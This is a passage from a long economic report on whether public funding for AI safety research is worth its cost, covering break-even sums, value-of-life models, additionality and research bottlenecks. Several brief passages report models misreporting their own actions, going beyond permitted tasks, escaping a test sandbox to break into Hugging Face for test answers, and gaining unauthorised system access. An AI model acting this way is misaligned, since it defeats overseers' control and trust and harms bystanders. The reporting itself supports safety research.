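For a rare catastrophe, the avoidable loss is the damage multiplied by its probability. A 5 per cent chance of a $20 trillion disaster over the decade gives the same $1,000 billion as in the example. At a probability of 0.05 per cent, the expected loss is only $10 billion. The evaluator can also use the formula to find how likely the disaster must be for the research to break even. If the research would cut the probability by a twentieth and half of it is additional, the $10 billion spent breaks even,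 before discounting, when the original probability is at least 2 per cent. People who disagree about the risk can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

The additionality term is calculated from the government's point of view and leaves out what companies do with the money a grant frees. If the programme frees $5 billion of company money, and companies put it to a use worth $5 billion to society, the programme's net cost to society is $5 billion. The required cut is then 1 per cent again, even though only half the research is additional. Taxpayers paid the whole $10 billion, so the cut must still be 2 per cent for their money to prevent an equal amount of harm.

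The formula does not show whether the research can achieve the required cut of 1 or 2 per cent, so an evaluator also needs evidence of what similar projects have achieved. The detector for hidden instructions cost $2 million and prevented leaks that would have cost bystanders $1.2 million. A $10 billion programme could pay for 5,000 such projects, which would prevent $6 billion of harm to bystanders. The programme would not break even on that prevented harm alone, but it would do so comfortably if the gains to hospitals, developers and universities were included.

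### Putting a price on the risk of death

Many of the worst possible losses are deaths, and governments already put a value on preventing deaths when they set rules for road safety or pollution. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about $10 million or more.

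In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this value to the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones argues that if the danger would come once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how much of the risk the spending would remove. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

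At $100,000 each, the total for about 340 million Americans is $34 trillion. To break even, a $10 billion programme would then need to remove only 0.03 per cent of the risk, lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.9997 per cent. The calculation values only people alive today, so it does not depend on any view about future generations. However, it applies the value of a statistical life to a much larger risk than those used to estimate it. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a one-in-100 risk.

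Jones's full model adds a choice between consuming income and spending it to reduce the risk. A typical person lives through a period of, say, ten years, after which everyone either dies or survives. Spending on safety lowers the chance of death, but each additional dollar does less than the one before, and some of the risk may be impossible to remove. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do more good if consumed.

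In the baseline case, the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has measured how effective such spending is. In the model, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

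| Change to Jones's baseline | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent without spending | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as a population the size of today's | 29.5% |

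Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the share of runs with no spending fell to about an eighth.

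These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that Jones starts from. The baseline recommendation, to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, costs about $134,000 per person at today's income. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of income over a whole ten-year period, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so spending looks ten times cheaper than it is. Jones's approximate test for whether any spending is worthwhile multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). Spending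 is worthwhile if the result exceeds 1, and here it is 3. But ten years of spending costs ten times as much as one year, and correcting for that gives 0.3, or about 0.4 without the approximation. The model's optimal spending in the baseline case would then be zero.

A large programme could still be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points. It would break even if spending a year's GDP could eliminate about 85 per cent of the removable risk instead of the baseline 50 per cent, which is within the range Jones considers. Some spending would also be worthwhile in the baseline case if future people were counted as in the last row of the table,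 since that triples the value of avoiding extinction. This check uses Jones's March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the chapter published later, Jones still says that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered.

A 2025 *New York Times* column, reprinted by DT Next as *Future-proofing*, compares his figure of 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $300 billion, with actual spending. It cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese, based on grant databases, that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The comparison suggests that the field is very small relative to the possible loss, but it does not show that another $100 million, let alone $300 billion, would reduce the risk enough to justify the spending.

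In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compare a world with risky AI to one in which the yearly payment makes a good outcome certain. The 10 per cent is therefore the most that society should pay for complete safety, which no research programme can offer. To judge whether more research is worth its cost, an evaluator would still need to know how much of the risk that research would remove.

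### Cheaper ways to save lives

A programme can be worth its cost and still be a poor use of money. The $10 million value of a statistical life is the most a government should pay to prevent one expected death. If road barriers or vaccines can prevent deaths for $1 million per death, the government should usually fund those first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $10 billion safety programme lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. Among 340 million Americans, that would prevent 3,400 expected deaths at about $2.9 million each, which easily passes the $10 million test. But spending the same money on the road barriers would prevent 10,000 deaths, and the engineers would have crash statistics to support their estimate.

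Including people in other countries brings the population to 8 billion, so the same reduction in risk prevents 80,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each, which is cheaper than the road barriers. Counting future generations would lower the cost per life further. However, governments spend most of their money on their own citizens, and the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries may save lives for much less than $125,000.

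Cheap opportunities also run out, so safety research may be better value for a government that has already built the most useful barriers. How these options rank depends mainly on how much each reduces the risk of death. Researchers have measured this for many health and transport programmes, but the figure for AI safety research, a thousandth of a percentage point, is a guess. If the true effect were a tenth as large, the programme would cost $29 million per American life saved and fail even the $10 million test.

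### Gains from wider use

Safer AI may also bring benefits because people use it more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* cites polling in which just 32 per cent of Americans trust AI, and argues that low trust will slow the adoption of valuable uses. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that companies that rush untrustworthy models to market will scare away customers.

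According to the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, the most versatile forms of machine learning are not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. It proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in safety-critical "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Any return on that money could come largely from new uses of AI rather than from avoiding accidents in existing ones.

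A serious accident could also slow the adoption of AI from companies that had no part in it. Jason Matheny of RAND told a congressional committee in 2023 that a major AI accident could cost the United States its lead in the technology, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. If so, research that prevents such an accident also protects the value of safe systems that the public would otherwise have rejected.

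The value of wider use is the surplus from the additional use. In the document-agent example, that is $165,000 for each hospital group that buys, counting the gains to the group, the developer and the university. If better safety testing persuades ten more groups to buy the agent, the total gain is $1.65 million. If those groups would have bought it two years later anyway, the gain is only the surplus from those two extra years of use.

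Trust is valuable only when the system deserves it. If a reassuring label persuades ten hospitals to buy an AI agent that leaks records, adoption rises and patients are worse off. The evaluator must therefore subtract the harm caused by additional use from its benefits. Jackson applies this reasoning to countries, arguing that a country that adopts advanced AI later but manages accidents better could have larger net benefits than one that adopts it first.

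The evidence that low trust holds back adoption is limited. A poll on trust does not show how many people avoid a useful product because of their doubts. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only a fifth had mature arrangements for governing them. Some companies are therefore adopting agents before they have good controls, and safety research may do little to increase their use of AI and benefit them more by reducing accidents. The gain from wider use is likely to be largest in fields such as medicine and defence, where a buyer or regulator can refuse a system until someone shows that it works.

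### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which can add to the risk. The developer of a more useful model can sell more of it and use the revenue to train a more powerful one sooner. If the more powerful model can help someone build a weapon or can escape its operators' control, the evaluator should subtract part of the harm from the value of the safety research.

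The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI follow human intent, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. The example shows that safety work can improve products. How much risk it adds is unknown, because nobody has established how much later powerful chatbots would have arrived without the method.

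Public programmes now support safety work that could also make AI more capable. ARIA's tools for proving that software is correct could make AI agents better programmers. The Stanford team's planned test of training speed could let evaluators directly measure the effect of at least one grant on capabilities.

Even a small acceleration could matter. In the break-even example, a $10 billion programme cut losses of $100 billion a year by 1 per cent, which saved $10 billion over ten years. If the programme also brought the harmful systems into use one month earlier, the extra month of losses would be about $8.3 billion, leaving a net saving of only $1.7 billion.

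However, earlier AI also brings earlier benefits, which might be worth more than $8.3 billion. Whether an acceleration is a gain or a loss then depends on the risk of catastrophe, the number that experts dispute most. Growiec and Prettner estimate that society should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent, even if the technology raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also helped them to live longer. An evaluator would count almost any acceleration as a loss using Growiec and Prettner's result, but might count it as a gain using Jones's.

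Some economists also argue that faster progress can reduce the total danger because, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes, it can bring safety sooner as well as danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to face great risks but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on reducing them. Faster growth would shorten that period. The argument depends on safety improving as countries get richer, so it gives less support to speeding up progress in ways that make AI models more powerful before anyone has learned to control them.

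Defenders of safety research can also reply that companies would soon have found the same improvements themselves. A grant of a few million dollars is small next to private spending on AI and is unlikely to change the industry's pace by much. But if companies would have found the method anyway, they might also have found its safety benefits, and the grant would deserve less credit for those. The reply works best for projects that companies have little reason to fund and that add little to what a model can do, such as independent tests for hidden backdoors. It works less well for a method that makes training cheaper, because companies would want that regardless of its safety benefits.

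## Whether companies would have done the research anyway

In the break-even example, the programme had to prevent twice as much harm to cover its cost if companies would have done half the research anyway. Nobody can observe what companies would have done, but an evaluator can ask, for each project, whether a developer had a good reason to pay for it.

### How to judge a single project

Companies' stated plans are the easiest evidence to find. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of its most important safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists preventing theft and dangerous use of its models among the areas where the company most needs to improve. A grant for work that a developer has already announced probably adds little, unless the developer later drops the plan.

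Often a company would have done the work, but later or in secret. If a grant brings a detector into use two years early, the leaks prevented in those two years count as a benefit of the grant. If the company would have kept the detector for its own products, the benefit also includes the leaks prevented at customers of rival companies.

The Alignment Project could follow up with rejected applicants, but this would reveal little about companies, which may do similar research without applying for a grant.

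Public researchers sometimes find weaknesses that a company missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the American and British testing institutes "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic's engineers had strong reasons to look for the same weaknesses, so the public testers probably added something. But the engineers might have found them a few months later, and Anthropic has a reason to praise government agencies it works closely with.

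### The case that companies will pay

Developers lose sales when their products are unsafe. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some internal tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at complex tasks. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong while it continues to refine the model. That investigation is safety research, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to pay for it.

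Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn its developer $100 million a month until a successor replaces it. A three-month delay would then cost the developer $300 million. A research project that lowers the chance of such a delay by 10 percentage points would be worth $30 million to the developer, even if it cares nothing about the public.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes OpenAI's decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision followed months of public scrutiny of the company's security failures. The case shows that poor safety can lead a developer to shelve a product, but how much OpenAI spends on research to prevent such failures is unknown.

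Anthropic has also diverted staff from other work to safety, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year per technical expert, these engineers cost about $4.4 million a month, roughly five times the regular funding of the American testing centre. Much of this work was probably engineering rather than research, and it protected Anthropic's own systems and customers.

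The move was part of an earlier security drive, not a response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic now requires outside organisations to cut its less restricted models off from the internet by default when testing them.

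Some researchers go further and argue that safety work makes products better. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an early 2025 essay from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, points out that nearly all the major developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback because their products could not compete without it. It lists ten other methods that its authors consider both safer and more capable. In one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions to maths problems instead of copying correct ones, and the models matched others trained on far more data.

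The list includes only successes, and several of the methods mainly improve a model's reasoning, so it is debatable whether they count as safety research. If the essay is right about them, companies will pay for such methods and public money will add little. But the essay also argues for government support for neglected ideas. It compares safety research to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, partly because governments supported it before it was profitable. On that view, public money is most likely to add something early, before companies can tell which ideas will sell.

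In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes a narrower version of the commercial argument. AI models still present false statements as fact, which discourages banks and other cautious customers from relying on them. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout therefore expects competition to lead developers to spend considerable amounts on preventing frequent accidents that harm their own customers.

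### The case that they will pay too little

Bystanders harmed by a developer's product can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a test environment with no internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had not bought anything or taken part in the test. A developer has a financial reason to prevent such harm only if courts make it pay, regulators punish it, or the news drives away its customers.

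Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* uses the incident to argue that Congress should fund research on reliable AI. The advocacy group says companies will not do enough of this research because competition pushes them to build more capable models first and because the work is extremely difficult. For example, methods for interpreting models still explain only part of their behaviour, and no known defence reliably withstands attack.

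The first reason supports public funding better than the second. Research that is difficult for a company is also difficult for a university with a public grant, so difficulty alone lowers the return for everyone. It justifies public money only if companies give up on hard problems too early, perhaps because they need results within a year or two, or because rivals would share the gains.

Trout explains how competition can discourage research. A research project costs the same however many customers benefit, so a large developer has more reason to fund it than a small one. Suppose a project costs $10 million and saves $1 per customer in accident costs. A single developer with 12 million customers would save $12 million, so it would pay for the research. If four developers had 3 million customers each, the total savings would still be $12 million, but each would save only $3 million and none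 would pay. Publication makes this worse, because each developer can also wait for another to do the research and then use the result for free.

Trout expects this problem to be serious in AI safety because research results are easier to copy than factories or machines, and because fields such as control and interpretability are so new that much of the work is still basic research. Companies can tailor small improvements in existing methods to their own models, so they have less reason to copy or withhold that kind of research.

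A developer also weighs safety research against other ways to spend its money. More computing and data reliably make a model more capable, but research on a rare catastrophe may never earn anything. A start-up that will run out of money unless it grows quickly has even less reason to prepare for such an event. Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people.

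In a survey that Trout also cites, 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to receive more priority. The survey measured opinions about priorities, and a company could be spending too little on safety even if most experts were satisfied. The evidence also predates OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision weakens the claim that developers always put speed first, but it concerned faults that users would have noticed, and Trout's argument is strongest for rare disasters.

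Companies sometimes jointly fund research that none of them would pay for alone. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one careless company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up an institute that inspects plants and conducts research, and the industry's mutual insurer now covers only the institute's members. American car insurers also fund a joint institute, which develops safer technology and rates cars for crash safety. AI developers or their insurers could do the same, so an evaluator should not assume that research will go undone just because no single company would pay for it. But the nuclear operators acted only after an accident, and Trout thinks the threat of stricter regulation has helped to keep their arrangement working. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes compulsory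 insurance to get AI companies to share the cost of research.

### A model of who pays for safety

Developers sell many of their models to other businesses, which can pay for safety themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer, the provider, that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The AI model reduces the agencies' costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency is then fined or its reputation suffers, and the provider pays nothing directly.

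Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting data to train the model to behave well.
2. Each agency negotiates the price of access with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, because everyone makes earlier decisions with the later ones in mind. In a simple case, an agency's cost per sale is:

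cost = a + b / (k + √n)

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. The agency collects *k* units of safety data and the provider collects *n*. The formula uses the square root of *n* because general data suits an agency's particular business less well than the agency's own data. A hundred units from the provider are as useful as 10 from the agency.

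Each agency adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves. It therefore has a target for total safety, and makes up the difference between that target and what the provider's data contributes. If the target is 30 and the provider's data is worth 10, the agency adds 20. If the provider's data is worth 15, the agency adds only 15, so the customer gets an equally safe product either way.

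The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are 20 agencies, each with a target of 30, a unit of data costs everyone the same, and each negotiation gives the provider half of what the agency gains from using the model. The industry's total cost is lowest when the provider collects 100 units and each agency collects 20, for a total of 500. But the provider must pay for its data before negotiating and receives only half of what it saves the agencies, so it collects only 25 units. Each agency must then collect 25, and the total rises to 525. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

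In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the product less safe. If the provider invests so much that the agencies add nothing, its decision affects safety, and it may invest too little or too much for the industry as a whole.

The agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but mostly a transfer within the industry. The table gives illustrative figures for the size of this effect with five agencies, calculated from Tsoy's formulas for a fixed investment by the provider.

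| How similar the agencies' services are (0 to 1) | Safety level compared with the best for industry profit | Safety level compared with the best for industry and consumers together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% higher | 13% lower |
| 0.5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

Safety can therefore exceed the level that maximizes the industry's profit and still be too low once consumers' interests are included. The last column includes what consumers gain from buying the service but leaves out the direct harm accidents do to them. Counting that harm would raise the best level of safety if more training could prevent most of it.

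As long as the agencies in the model are still adding their own data, subsidizing them makes the final product safer, but subsidizing the provider only saves the agencies money. Once the agencies have stopped adding data, only a subsidy to the provider makes the product safer. Government funding for a developer's routine safety training could therefore leave the final product no safer, even if the developer does more training than before.

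For these results, Tsoy assumes that errors are small and fairly frequent, with no catastrophes, and that no agency can use AI to drive its rivals out of business. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI model less useful, because the firms have already chosen the balance they want between safety and usefulness and the data only brings the model closer to it. That balance can be hard to find in practice. OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra involved a trade-off, because an agent has to stay within its permitted tasks but also keep going when it meets an obstacle.

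The assumption that the provider pays nothing for accidents matters less than it seems. If the law moved part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its price by the same amount and nobody would change their investment.

The most important limitation is that safety investment in the model means doing more of something that already works. All the benefits of that investment go to the provider's own customers, and rivals cannot copy them. The model therefore applies better to routine safety training than to research that produces new methods, where Trout's argument about copying is more relevant. Tsoy also derives the results from theory and does not test them against data on company spending.

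### Evidence from other fields

Several studies of research outside AI safety have measured whether public money displaces private money or attracts more of it. The effect is difficult to measure because governments may fund industries where companies were about to expand their research anyway. Both kinds of spending then rise together, even if neither causes the other.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this problem by using defence budgets, which often change for military and political reasons. According to the version published in 2025, they compared private research spending with earlier government funding across industries in many rich countries and across individual French firms. They used predicted changes in defence research to isolate changes in public funding that companies' own plans had not caused. In the 2019 version,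 a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

How much company spending each public dollar attracts depends on how much each side already spends. If the government spends $20 million in an industry and companies spend $100 million, an extra $2 million of public money attracts $5 million from companies, or $2.50 per dollar. If companies spend only $20 million, it attracts $1 million, or 50 cents per dollar. ITIF (2019) uses a slightly lower estimate of 4.3 per cent and calculates that the $70 billion the US government spent on defence research in 2004 attracted roughly the same amount from companies. This calculation is less reliable than the percentage itself because it applies a result about changes in funding to an entire budget.

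Applying the percentage to AI safety produces an absurd result. Ten per cent of the roughly $215 million in public money counted earlier is about $21 million, and five per cent of the $109 billion in private American AI investment is about $5.5 billion, so each public dollar for safety would attract about $250 from companies. A sensible calculation would need the amount companies spend on safety research, which nobody has published for the industry as a whole.

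Companies may also respond more strongly to public funding for defence research than for AI safety research. A government that pays for research on a new aircraft may later buy hundreds of them, so companies invest in the hope of winning the contract. Few safety grants offer the prospect of such a large contract. Higher spending can also raise the salaries of the same researchers instead of producing more research, especially where experts are scarce.

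Moretti and colleagues also find that government research in one country raises private research in the same industry abroad. A British grant could therefore lead an American developer to spend more on safety. They find that the additional private research raises productivity, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens find no clear productivity gain from American defence research.

Other evidence also suggests that public money tends to attract private money, though in smaller amounts. Campbell and colleagues estimated that each federal dollar attracted 25 cents of private money. Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH grants led to more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that NIH funding increased patents and did not displace private investment, but gives no figures.

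These are averages across many projects, so some individual grants may have displaced private money completely. In the detector example, a $2 million grant raises total research spending by only $1.2 million if a company drops its plan to spend $0.8 million. If the grant instead attracts 25 cents of private money per dollar, total research spending rises by $2.5 million. An evaluator who doesn't know which is more likely should calculate the return for both.

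The Alignment Project is a small piece of evidence from AI safety itself. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund's money, so at least one developer was willing to pay for research that it does not control and that its rivals may use. The British government may have attracted that money by setting up the fund, or OpenAI may have intended to spend it on outside safety research anyway, in which case the fund only changed who chose the projects.

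### Sorting projects by what a developer could earn

An evaluator can estimate whether a company would have done the research anyway by comparing the project's cost with its value to the developer best placed to use the result. This can be done before awarding a grant. The value includes additional sales and avoided delays and accident costs, but not gains to bystanders or rivals, and the developer will discount gains that arrive late. If the value is well above the cost, the developer would probably have done the research itself. If it is far below, the research probably depends on public money or on a group of companies sharing the cost.

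The evaluator should base these estimates on product plans, sales forecasts and published safety goals where possible, because an applicant has a reason to understate its profit. A reader commenting on the AE Studio essay raised the related problem that companies could get safety subsidies for research that mainly makes their models more capable. Such projects would tend to fail this test, because the developer could profit from them even if they were labeled as safety research.

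The first example is a $10 million project to stop AI agents from going beyond their permitted tasks. Under the invented figures for a delayed release, the result would be worth $30 million to the developer. The developer would pay for the project even if every rival copied the method, so a grant to the developer would have additionality close to zero. A grant to a university for the same work could still add value for smaller companies if the developer would have kept its method secret from them.

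The detector for hidden instructions is a closer case. The $1.7 million that a developer would earn from 20 hospital groups after two years is worth about $1.5 million today at 6 per cent, less than the $2 million cost, so a grant would be fully additional. But each additional customer would bring in another $85,000, so with 27 hospital groups the detector would pay for itself and the grant would add nothing. The sales forecast could easily be wrong by that much. Even with 20 customers, a grant of about $0.5 million would make the project worthwhile for the developer, so a government that paid the full $2 million would spend four times as much as it needed to.

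The last example is a public test for hidden backdoors, flaws that make a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Suppose the test costs $2 million to develop and is worth $0.5 million to each of eight developers and $4 million to bystanders. No developer would pay for it alone. Four could split the cost and break even, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Unless the industry already has a joint body like the nuclear operators' institute, a grant for this test would probably replace almost no private spending. A developer also has little reason to pay for a test its own model might fail, and customers and regulators would have less reason to trust a test the developer had designed for itself.

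## What limits safety research besides money

A grant can achieve very little even if it displaces no private spending. For example, funding the public test for hidden backdoors may not help if nobody qualified is free to design it, or if developers refuse to let outsiders run it on their models. The *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage stops extra money from producing more useful research, and an evaluator who ignores it will expect too much from a larger budget.

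### How to find the bottleneck

An evaluator can ask which input, if increased slightly, would raise useful output most for its cost. Suppose a government has $50 million, enough for 100 projects at $0.5 million each. Every project needs an experienced supervisor, and only 40 are free. The first 40 projects make good use of $20 million. The other $30 million goes to weaker projects without a supervisor, or to higher pay as universities compete for the same 40 people.

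Suppose also that a supervised project produces benefits worth $1.5 million and an unsupervised one $0.25 million. If the government funds all 100 projects, it spends $50 million and gets $75 million in benefits, but $60 million of those benefits come from the 40 supervised projects. The table compares ways to spend the $30 million that would go to the other 60, again with invented numbers.

| Use of the last $30 million | Additional benefits |
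|---|---|
| 60 projects without supervisors | $15 million |
| Higher pay for the people on the first 40 projects | None |
| Train 30 supervisors at $0.5 million each, then fund 30 more projects | $45 million |

Training supervisors would beat the unsupervised projects as long as it cost less than $2.5 million per supervisor, before discounting. Training takes longer, but a two-year delay at a discount rate of 5 per cent would only reduce the $45 million to about $41 million. The new supervisors could also guide other projects afterwards.

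Evaluators don't know what a project would yield with or without a supervisor, so they have to look for signs of shortage. Pay rises for people who are hard to find, and applicants queue for computing time or model access. Funders leave money unspent when they can't find good projects and turn good proposals away when they are short of money.

The evidence on whether money limits AI safety research is mixed. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the British scheme for protecting the systems around AI received more than 300 applications for 20 grants. If many of the rejected proposals were good, these funds were short of money.

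Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, is by contrast short of people rather than money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. (That exceeds McAleese's estimate for the whole world in the same year, so his estimate was probably too low or counted fewer kinds of work.) For 2026 it expects to give about $1 billion from its main donor for AI work of all kinds, more than four times the public total. Yet in a statement in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder describes many critical gaps for which it has received no good applications. It closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could look for people to fill those gaps. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety.

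The British funds chose among projects that researchers had already designed, while Coefficient Giving wants organisations that don't exist yet, such as more specialised auditors of AI systems. A government could probably find good proposals by running another call like the Alignment Project, at least on a similar scale. To get new organisations, it would need skilled grantmakers as well as money.

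### Experienced researchers and supervisors

MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with funding could grow only slowly, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision, which makes it hard for juniors to gain experience.

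MATS has a financial interest in this finding, since it raises money to train researchers, and it describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. Its admission rates support the finding only in part. It accepted 4.3 per cent of applicants in summer 2025, down from 33 per cent three years earlier, so there is no shortage of juniors who want to enter the field. But it accepted only 27 per cent of the researchers who applied to be mentors in winter 2026, so plenty of people are willing to supervise. The shortage may be of people whom MATS considers good at supervising, or of places on its programme.

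Some larger organisations in the interviews had room to grow but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers. A government institute with a hiring freeze would have the same problem, and a larger grant budget would not solve it.

Frontier developers employ many of the experienced safety researchers. MATS says the mentors for its summer 2026 programme came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and several non-profits. A public programme that needs the companies' researchers must either persuade the companies to lend them or outbid the companies for them.

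In the survey *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts in AI safety and ethics also named time as the biggest practical obstacle to studies with human participants, ahead of funding and access to participants. Money can relieve some of this shortage, for example by paying someone else to teach a professor's classes, but it can't quickly increase the number of professors.

### Computing power

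Training and testing large models takes specialised chips, and frontier developers have far more of them than universities do. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a presentation on the AI Forge programme, describes companies as having vast computing power but a narrow research focus, and universities as having broad interests but little computing power. Under AI Forge, companies are to supply computing power and credits for using their models.

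Changes in what MATS gives its trainees suggest that computing is becoming a larger part of the cost of safety research. In summer 2026, each trainee received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. For the autumn, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 for computing. Computing support rose from 80 per cent of the stipend to 160 per cent. This could mean that researchers were short of computing before, or that they now do more expensive experiments.

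According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), how far computing holds back research at the frontier "is not publicly established". In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named computing as a possible limit in 11 interviews, but some thought that engineers would overcome it. They were discussing AI research in general, and some safety experiments are much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested each new training method for about half an hour on a single chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, training with 150 such methods would cost about $225.

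Safety research on the largest models competes with a developer's other uses for its chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that gives 50 per cent of its computing to making models more capable, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. These shares are assumptions. Doubling the safety share would take a tenth of the computing used for capability research or a ninth of the computing that goes to customers. In the model, which cut does less harm depends on how much computing customers will get once the developer has finished advancing the frontier. If they will get a lot, slowing capability research delays a large gain, so the developer should take the chips from current customers.

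A government can rent computing for a university without a developer's cooperation, but the university can use it to study frontier models only if it also has access to the models.

### Access to models and adoption of results

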